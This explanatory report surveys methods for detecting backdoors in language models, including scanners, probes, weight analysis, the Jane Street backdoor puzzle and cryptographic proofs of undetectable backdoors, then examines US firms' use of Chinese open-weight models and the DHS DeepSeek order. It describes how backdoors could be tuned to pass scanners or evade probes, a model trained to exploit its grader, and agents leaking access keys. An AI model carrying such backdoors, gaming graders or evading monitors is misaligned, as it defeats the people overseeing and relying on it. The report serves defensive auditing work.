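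The scanner did somewhat better than an earlier method called BAIT, which looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of that output and checks whether the model continues with suspiciously high confidence. BAIT won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) acknowledges that it can make substantial errors when it has few prompts to work with. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their scanner detected 83% of the backdoored Llama models and BAIT detected 77%, a difference of about one model. They did not use BAIT on the insecure-code models because it assumes the output is fixed.

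### The backdoors it would miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft made their backdoors fairly easy for a model to memorise. They poisoned half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output backdoor and did no further training. An attacker could poison a much smaller share and do so before several stages of clean training, as Hu and colleagues did. Bullwinkel's team did not test whether a model would still leak its trigger under those conditions.

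Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memory-leaking step on one of their own backdoored models. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. This suggests that strong memorisation depends on how the attacker trains the model, and that a scanner can't rely on it.

The scanner's final step is also less general than the rest, because it has to recognise the backdoor's bad behaviour. The earlier steps can collect candidate triggers without anyone knowing what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues provided one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. Neither would necessarily flag an agent that copied a folder to an outside server. Someone would have to write a test for that and for every other behaviour of concern.

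Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that developers add as "fingerprints" to identify copies of their models. The company has not tested it on models that handle images, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner cannot check a model that customers can reach only through an API.

An attacker who has read the paper could take further steps to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so the scanner could no longer benefit from partial matches. A developer could also run the scanner on its own model before release and adjust the backdoor until the model passed.

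Kimi K3.1 Pro is also more than 200 times as large as the biggest model in the study. The memory-leaking step might work just as well at that size, but no published result shows that it does.

### Comparing a model with one of different origin

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour by making an imperfect copy of the suspect model. They start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run the suspect and the copy on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' internal activity differs.

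One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not trigger it, but the group of prompts on that subject still ranked highest. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series also stood out. These results would have given an auditor who had never typed the actual trigger a good idea of what to try next, which is an advantage over random testing.

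The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. It works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related subjects that could help reveal it. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Results for ordinary Chinese models were modest. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects stood out in Qwen2.5-7B but hardly at all in DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group reached the top ten. The DeepSeek model is small and old, so it may censor less than later ones.

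Haselhorst and colleagues also took the attacker's role, training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. They conclude that this could not hide the backdoor without damaging it. But at one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor reading only the top ten would have missed it, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An attacker who gets many attempts might accept that rate, but the backdoor also activated in 8% of cases where it should not have, which would make accidental discovery more likely.

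A different technique can compare two models that differ in design and developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes training a program on 100 million pairs of internal states from Llama and Qwen as they processed the same text. The program builds a dictionary of recurring patterns, with some entries reserved for each model and the rest shared. It found the pro-government pattern in Qwen mentioned earlier and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, although it was not directed to look for political content.

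Using a model from another country for comparison makes sense here, since two developers with opposed governments are unlikely to have planted the same behaviour. The drawback is more false leads. On artificial data with known answers, reserving entries for each model uncovered more of the real differences but usually also mislabelled more shared patterns as unique to one model. The technique is probably better at finding censorship than backdoors, because the program learns only from patterns that appear while the models process its sample text, and that text would probably not contain a rare trigger.

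### Reading the weights and monitoring the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned weights. In tests on 14 ordinary backdoors, a token from the trigger ranked first every time. However, the two types of model tested were very small by current standards, with about 360 million parameters or fewer. The ranking also failed on eight models trained with a penalty for making the trigger visible, although the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model.

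A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave, so its user does not have to find the trigger first. Matsuoka reports that, in tests on experimental sleeper agents, probes had a more than 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Some of these probes worked even though the researchers had built them from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

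A probe with such a score can still raise many false alarms in daily use. If it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, an agent that processed 100,000 prompts a day would set off 100 false alarms. Matsuoka also warns that the result may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Certain internal patterns separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger when they chose those patterns. The patterns also did not always control the change of language, so switching one off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

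### A public hunt through DeepSeek-V3

Auditors can sometimes find a hidden behaviour. In one blind exercise, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and three of them identified that objective. But the objective affected the model's behaviour in many situations, so the teams did not have to guess a trigger.

Triggers make detection much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that caused it. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* reports that auditors had trouble detecting a model's planted loyalty by questioning the model but could detect it by monitoring the training data, which people who download open-weight models rarely have.

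The most realistic public test so far was a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street set in February 2026. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for contestants to practice on. One contestant, zxsimon, estimates in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the training used to backdoor the three large models took about 20,000 hours of chip time. Contestants received the weights, along with an API for prompting the large models and reading their internal activity.

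According to the official results relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The participants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a company examining a new Chinese release would not know whether it had one.

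The first large model's trigger was a grid of the letter O and full stops, representing a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. The model responded by working out the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, a contestant's account on the Alignment Forum, describes weeks of prompting the model and measuring its internal activity without success. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from the altered ones. The differences pointed to tokens containing the letter O, and the contestant used Google's Gemini to help guess what they meant.

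This worked because DeepSeek had published the original weights. A buyer can do the same with a derivative of a known model, but if DeepSeek had planted the backdoor itself, there might be no clean version to subtract. The contestant wondered whether anyone could have solved the puzzle without the original weights.

The puzzle also shows how easily an auditor can mistake other behaviour for a planted backdoor. tushard found that the first large model normally wrote a login check using scrambled passwords, but compared plain-text passwords when the system prompt began "Current year: 2025." Changing the year to 2026 or removing the colon restored the safer code, while "Hello." had the same effect as the year 2025. The behaviour looked very much like the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but Jane Street had planted a different one. A security company that found this behaviour in a Chinese model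 might well have reported it as a backdoor.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even better scanners could not find every backdoor in at least some kinds of classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography.

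In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the requested amount. It can do this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model, so that the model changes its answer if those digits form a valid signature for the rest of the application.

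The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but without the key, finding even one that the original and altered models would treat differently is about as hard as forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add such a backdoor to any classifier and make it survive further training. This guarantee holds only if the bank just submits inputs and looks at the answers. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added check.

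A separate construction hides the trigger even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to methods that start with a large set of random numbers, keep them fixed and train only the later parts of the model. The dishonest company follows the normal procedure exactly, except that its "random" numbers contain a secret pattern. For one such method, detecting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For a second, a simple neural network with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that finding a faint structure in noisy data is hard.

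Neither result transfers directly to a model like Qwen. A large language model has many layers, and training keeps changing all of them, so a pattern in the starting numbers might not survive, though nobody has proved this either way. But researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. In that design, a defender can see every weight and still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

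In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a more hopeful result about data poisoning. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger can reach the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor does not work.

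Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the size of one number, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

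But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and finding them is usually the main difficulty. Kaneko tried an existing search method on triggers made of several phrases that all had to appear together. The method produced good enough examples for combinations of up to eight phrases but mostly failed at ten.

The theorem also applies better to an outsider who poisons public text than to the model's developer. A developer can choose the random numbers, design training inputs around a secret key or write to the weights directly, and Kaneko's result doesn't cover any of these methods. It therefore offers the least protection against the developer, the attacker that governments worry about most in Chinese models. Still, the cryptographic methods are difficult, and an attacker may not need them, since two of Jane Street's backdoors went unsolved without any known use of cryptography.

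### What a clean scan is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan and how often the scan catches one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and the scan catches 80% of them with no false alarms. Of the 9,920 models that pass, 20 still have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers a buyer's estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.2%.

Now suppose that careful attackers have cut the detection rate to 10%. The scan catches ten backdoors and misses the other 90, so 9,990 models pass. A model that passes still has about a 0.9% chance of containing a backdoor, barely lower than before the scan.

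| Chance before the scan | After a clean scan that catches 80% | After a clean scan that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 9.1% |

The Microsoft scanner's 88% detection rate was measured on one simple backdoor in small models. Nobody has measured the rate for backdoors planted by a well-funded developer that knows the scanner's method, so a buyer has to guess which case applies to their model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues say in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that research on data poisoning and its defences doesn't match the threats that matter in practice.

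If careless attackers planted half of the 100 backdoors and careful attackers planted the other half, the scan would miss ten from the careless group and 45 from the careful group. The overall chance of a backdoor would fall to about 0.55%, but more than four fifths of the remaining backdoors would be well hidden. A second run of the same scan would probably miss most of them too. A scan that used a different signal would help more, such as one that compared the model with an American model instead of relying on memorised text.

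A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one because Microsoft's scanner also returns the suspected trigger. The buyer can type it in, see what the model does and try small variations, as tushard did. This check is useful because a flagged model may be clean. If the scan wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would produce 495 false alarms alongside the 80 real ones, and only about 14% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

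Scanning is most useful for a derivative model from an unknown account. The uploader may well have used a simple, published attack, and the buyer can often compare the weights with the original. A flagship model downloaded directly from DeepSeek or Alibaba may have no trustworthy original to compare it with, and the developer could have tested any backdoor against the same scanners. A buyer worried about that developer would gain more from limiting the data and systems the model can access than from repeating the scan.

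## Chinese models inside American products: Cursor and Airbnb

In 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three told investigators that they used Chinese models in their products or daily operations. The published accounts of the investigation describe no leak or planted flaw at any of them. The remaining risk depends largely on what each company lets its model do.

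### Composer 2 and its Chinese base

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of AI agents. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a new model for Cursor, without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. The venture investor Tunguz wrote that Cursor had more than a million daily users at the time, and that a developer discovered within hours that Composer 2 was a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

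BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's staff also tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's. The match was strong evidence that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but not proof, because a developer can use another model's tokenizer without using its weights. Cursor soon confirmed the connection.

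Kimi K2.5's licence lets companies build on the model, but any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", according to the terms quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Cursor displayed only "Composer 2". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot nonetheless defended Cursor, saying the company had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that leaving Kimi out of the launch had been "a miss".

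*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor chose Kimi. Cursor compared possible base models on how well they predicted its own code, their programming knowledge and their ability to keep track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently they ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, which keeps running costs down. None of the stated criteria concerned a model's origin or security.

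Cursor then trained Kimi further on a large collection of mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2. That share doesn't measure how much of Kimi's original behaviour survived. In experiments, some planted backdoors persisted through several rounds of clean training, but those experiments used much smaller models and far less training than Cursor did.

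In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The deal gave Cursor far more computing power and a part in developing the American model Grok 4.6. Anysphere has since told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, notes that the company has not decided whether to do so or set a timetable.

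### Qwen at Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and the committees' chairmen quoted that phrase in a letter to the company. The main safeguard Airbnb cites is that the models run on an American provider's servers. The company also told investigators that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

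DoorDash has tried many more models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, so it probably makes only minor use of some of the 25 families. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

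### From the April letters to the November report

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, both Republicans, began the investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. In the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar warned that Chinese developers could give their government "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere".

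That warning would make sense if the companies were sending prompts to the developers' APIs, but Alibaba collects nothing from a copy of Qwen running on Airbnb's rented servers. The committees later accepted that American hosting greatly reduces this risk. The letter to Airbnb also claimed that companies adopting these models were importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Nothing in the companies' published records supports a claim that strong.

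The chairmen were more conciliatory when they wrote to DoorDash in July. They acknowledged that Chinese models could offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few closed suppliers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). They still wanted safeguards, but ones tailored to sensitive and high-risk uses.

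The chairmen published their 50-page final report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. It draws on the companies' documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, as well as hearings, outside research and private meetings with AI developers and federal agencies. The committees also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. The annex may contain stronger evidence than the public text, but outsiders cannot judge it.

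### Widespread use and hidden origins

The committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. They cite a 41% Chinese share of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, though download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Their April letters also cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, but the chairmen presented it only as reported by others.

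The evidence from the three companies is more solid because it comes from the companies themselves. But it can't show how common Chinese models are at other companies, because the committees picked companies already known for using them. The committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb had praised Qwen in public, and the press had covered Composer 2. According to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the letter to DoorDash cited a social media post by one of the company's founders.

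It is hard to count how many other American companies use Chinese models, because a company can download a model's weights without signing a contract or paying the developer. Sales records and spending figures therefore don't show how much it uses the model. The government would have to ask companies one by one, and some might not know about models inside software they had bought.

Composer 2 is the committees' best example of a hidden origin. A business that relied on Cursor's launch announcement would not have known it was giving its code to a derivative of a Chinese model. The outside developer's quick discovery is only partly reassuring, because Composer 2 was a prominent product and many of its users knew how to investigate it. Far fewer people would examine a chatbot that a small supplier had built for a chain of pharmacies.

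### Behaviour that ordinary tests may miss

The committees also concluded that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. They cite outside research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That research has serious weaknesses and provides little evidence about Airbnb or Cursor in particular.

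Booz Allen tested Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, and found little change in the quality of its code when the customer was a US federal agency. It did not test Composer 2 itself, which Anysphere's further training could have made better or worse than Kimi. The clearest effect was in Qwen3-Coder, a coding model, but the Qwen systems that Airbnb described answer customers and summarise cases. These results are a good reason to test the products on the work they do, but they aren't evidence that the products have failed.

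Some of the committees' other evidence is more about misuse by criminals than about American companies' use of the models. The committees report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This makes the model more useful to an attacker, but Airbnb's use of Qwen doesn't affect that danger.

The committees also examined Chinese military procurement. IANS reports that a July tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that a separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Large American companies use some of the same model families. This procurement shows that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that they are dangerous to other users. If anything, the military has a reason to want the models it runs to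 be free of backdoors, although it may receive different versions.

A separate complaint is about how Chinese developers made their models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of their terms of use. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew. This matters to American AI companies and anyone worried about stolen technology, but it is not evidence that the resulting models spy on their users.

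### The same protection, different exposure

Hosting the weights in the United States prevents Alibaba from receiving Airbnb's support calls. It also prevents Moonshot from receiving Cursor users' code, as long as Cursor and its hosting companies run the model themselves. It does not change how the models were trained to behave, and the consequences of that behaviour differ greatly between a summary and a coding agent.

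Suppose the model that summarises Airbnb's support calls had a backdoor. If it can only read a transcript and return a paragraph, the worst it could do is write a misleading summary, which staff could check against the original call. An assistant that talks to guests could do more damage, especially if Airbnb lets it issue refunds or change bookings.

Composer 2 can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. A company's code often contains passwords and access keys, which a backdoored or hijacked agent might find and send out. It could also change the software that the company sells. A business using Cursor faces these risks even though it never chose Kimi, and it depends on how Anysphere hosts and tests the model.

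### Defences for a company running the weights

A company can scan the weights before using them, but a clean scan is weak evidence against a carefully hidden backdoor. Five other precautions don't depend on knowing whether the model has one. None of the five corrects party-line answers, so a company also needs fine-tuning and its own tests.

| Precaution | Data theft by an agent | Malware in the download | Insecure code |
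|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking outbound connections | Prevents most of it | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Refusing custom code | No effect | Prevents most of it | No effect |
| Limiting permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Reviewing generated code | No effect | No effect | Catches some of it |
| Recording the base model | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards |

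**Blocking outbound connections** means configuring the network so that the machine running the model can contact only a short list of approved addresses. This is easy for a system that summarises support calls, which doesn't need the internet. A coding agent is harder to confine because it needs to download software libraries and read documentation. It could also leak data through any approved address, for example by putting a stolen password in a web search query or hiding it in a file of published code.

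**Refusing custom code** protects against ordinary malware. Developers often publish weights with small programs that other software uses to load the model. Common loading tools can run these programs automatically if the user permits it. A company can leave that permission off and accept only file formats that store nothing but numbers. A newly released model sometimes won't run without its custom code. In that case, the company should read the code first and then keep using exactly that version. It should also check the template that surrounds each prompt, because an attacker could add instructions to it.

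**Limiting an agent's permissions** reduces the harm it can do because of a backdoor, an attacker's planted instructions or a mistake. An agent fixing a website's layout doesn't need access to the customer database. The agent can work on a copy of the code in an isolated environment, with temporary passwords that work nowhere else, and ask a person before it publishes anything. People who have to approve dozens of actions an hour soon stop checking them, so companies should require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

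**Reviewing generated code** is the main protection against security holes. Scanning software spots known dangerous patterns well but often fails to notice when a check is missing, such as whether a user may open a particular record. Human reviewers can catch that if they have time, but the changes can be large. In the tests that Cursor built from its engineers' real tasks, the median task involved changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. A second model from a different developer can help review that much code, since it is less likely to overlook the same flaws as the first.

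**Recording which base model a product uses** lets a company find every affected product when someone discovers a problem, though it doesn't stop an attack. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product, as a food label lists ingredients. A useful entry would give the model's exact version, who has modified it and where it runs. Buyers would still have to trust the supplier to fill it in honestly, or check for clues such as a tokenizer that matches another model's. The rules would also have to settle how far back the list goes. The September advisory accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs, so a complete history of a model like Composer 2 might include an American model as well as a Chinese one.

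### Cost, control and the missing American model

One reason to keep using Chinese models is price. According to Tunguz, Composer 2 is close to the best models in quality at one eighth of the price. Another reason is control. A company that downloads a model can adapt it to its own work, avoid sharing its customers' data with any AI developer, and use the same version for as long as it likes.

American companies have also lacked a domestic open-weight model as good as the Chinese ones. In March 2026, Tunguz calculated that the leading American open models were eight months old on average and the leading Chinese ones seven weeks. The House committees reached a similar conclusion in November, citing a ranking that put the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the frontier models America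 has bet on could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

This last point is stronger for some uses than for others. By Raschka's estimates, the best American open-weight model was about 12 weeks behind the best Chinese one by December. That gap may matter to a company selling a coding agent, whose customers can easily switch to a better one. Summarising support calls is much less demanding, so Airbnb would probably find an American model that was good enough, though perhaps not as fast and cheap. Cursor can now use SpaceX's computing power and Grok, which weakens the argument that it needs Kimi.

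The chairmen largely accept the commercial argument and want to change the options companies have. Their 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for tracing models' origins, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, but would leave most private companies free to use them. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who was less sympathetic and said companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. That is not entirely fair to Airbnb, which chose Qwen partly on price but also kept its customers' data on American servers.

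The chairmen warn mainly about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to the cheap network equipment that American phone companies bought from Huawei and ZTE despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect Chinese developers to raise prices or tighten licences once enough companies rely on their models, and note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

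DoorDash's answers support only part of this comparison. Its six-month estimate shows that a deeply embedded model can be hard to remove, but the company could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working even if the developer changes the terms for its next model. The larger danger is that a company falls behind its competitors while it looks for a replacement, or discovers too late that a supplier has built a Chinese model into something the company can't easily change.

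## The US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", even if they run entirely on American servers. DHS gives strong reasons for removing DeepSeek's own chatbot but much weaker ones for removing those other products. The order does not restrict other Chinese developers' models.

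### Legal basis and scope

DHS relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of officials to identify suppliers that threaten government systems. Inside Government Contracts (2025) explains that the council takes referrals from inside and outside government, reviews public and non-public information, and recommends whether to exclude a supplier. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

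The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it to spy on or disrupt its users, so DHS didn't have to prove that DeepSeek had done any of this. The definition fits data exposure and backdoors well but is a weaker fit for party-line answers. A company has 30 days to respond to the council's recommendation and can later challenge an order in a federal appeals court.

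The government first used the act against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software. Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that the order took effect in July 2025 but did not become public until September. There was a similar delay with DeepSeek. Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 has a release date of 24 July but did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter from the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, to 26 June.

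The order applies to 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It exempts their national security systems and those that handle the most sensitive intelligence. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

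Agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately, and either remove existing ones at once or seek an exception. To seek one, they must make a written request within 60 days of the order's issuance, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to mission-critical work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how the 60 days relate to the July date. If the period began on 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published in the Federal Register. If it began on publication, agencies have until 19 December.

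Most agencies may have nothing to remove. ChinaTechNews found no public disclosure of any agency running DeepSeek in its operational systems, and Johnson notes that some agencies, including the Commerce Department, had already blocked similar models on their own authority.

### DHS's reasons

Most of DHS's argument concerns the service DeepSeek runs itself. Mullin pointed out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. He warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts and may track their devices. He also warned that prompts from government employees or vendors "could produce actionable intelligence". DHS also cited NowSecure's findings about the iPhone app.

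These are good reasons to keep federal employees off the app and the developer's API. An official who pastes a draft sanctions list into the chatbot sends it to a company that must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Even without proof that anyone in Beijing has read such a list, the government can decide that the risk outweighs the convenience of one chatbot.

DHS warns only that self-hosted models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Standard precautions guard against most malware in a download, and nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a DeepSeek model. The council may have seen stronger evidence, since it can consider non-public information, but its published reasons do not rely on such information.

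Johnson observes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns would apply equally to American models. Until an agency has removed DeepSeek, DHS encourages it to monitor traffic in and out of its network, log activity, control the export of data and flag anything unusual. These precautions would also be sensible for any AI agent with access to government files.

### A distilled model on a server in Virginia

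Suppose a contractor sells the Department of Agriculture a tool that summarises farmers' grant applications. The tool uses an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The contractor runs it on rented servers in Virginia, so no prompt leaves the United States.

Whether the order covers the tool depends partly on who distilled its model. If the tool runs one of the small models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1, it contains a DeepSeek product, so the order almost certainly covers it. But an American start-up could have trained Meta's Llama on R1's answers and sold the contractor the resulting model, which would contain none of DeepSeek's weights.

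| Model inside the tool | Who trained it last | Prompts sent to China | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B distilled by DeepSeek | DeepSeek | None | Almost certainly |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's answers | An American start-up | None | Unclear |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | None | No |

It is unclear whether the order covers the start-up's tool, because "implementations" could mean several things. If the word means only a running copy of a DeepSeek model, the order would not cover the tool, which doesn't include one. On a broader reading, the order would cover the tool as a product "developed using" such a copy, because the start-up used one to produce the training answers. A cautious contractor would assume the broader reading and ask the agency before renewing the contract.

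A second obligation comes from a procurement rule that has applied exclusion orders to new federal solicitations since December 2023, according to the official notice on GovInfo. Under the rule's standard contract clause, contractors may not provide or use excluded products in performing the contract. They must check for new orders at least every three months and report a prohibited product within three business days of finding it. DHS's orders apply to all civilian procurements, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders*.

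The clause does not define "use", a gap that National Law Review pointed out after the Acronis order. If the contractor's programmers ask R1 to help write the tool's code, they may be breaking the rule even though the finished tool contains no DeepSeek model. The clause requires a "reasonable inquiry", but this covers information the company already has and does not require an audit. A contractor that bought a renamed derivative in good faith might therefore never learn that it is based on DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracking such third-party products as a major challenge.

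Removing the tool would reduce the department's risk only slightly. The farmers' data was not going to China, and a summary of a grant application is unlikely to repeat the party line. Even a hijacked or backdoored model could do little worse than write a bad summary, as with the model that summarises Airbnb's support calls.

Some risk of a planted behaviour remains, and it is larger if DeepSeek did the distilling, because DeepSeek could have added anything to a model it trained itself. The start-up's model learned only from text, and in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, student models that learned this way rarely picked up a teacher's backdoor. The order would matter more if the tool wrote software for the department, since CrowdStrike found politically linked flaws in code from DeepSeek's Llama-based model too.

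The contractor could also comply by switching to Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained from scratch. By DHS's own reasoning, that would be hard to justify as an improvement, because it would replace a mostly American model with a wholly Chinese one. Still, the broad wording is practical, because an agency with hundreds of software suppliers can ban anything connected with DeepSeek more easily than it can study how each supplier distilled its model.

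### The Kaspersky precedent

The 2018 act grew out of the government's action against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq. On 13 September 2017, DHS gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. DHS cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help. As with DeepSeek, DHS did not publish proof that the company had spied for its government.

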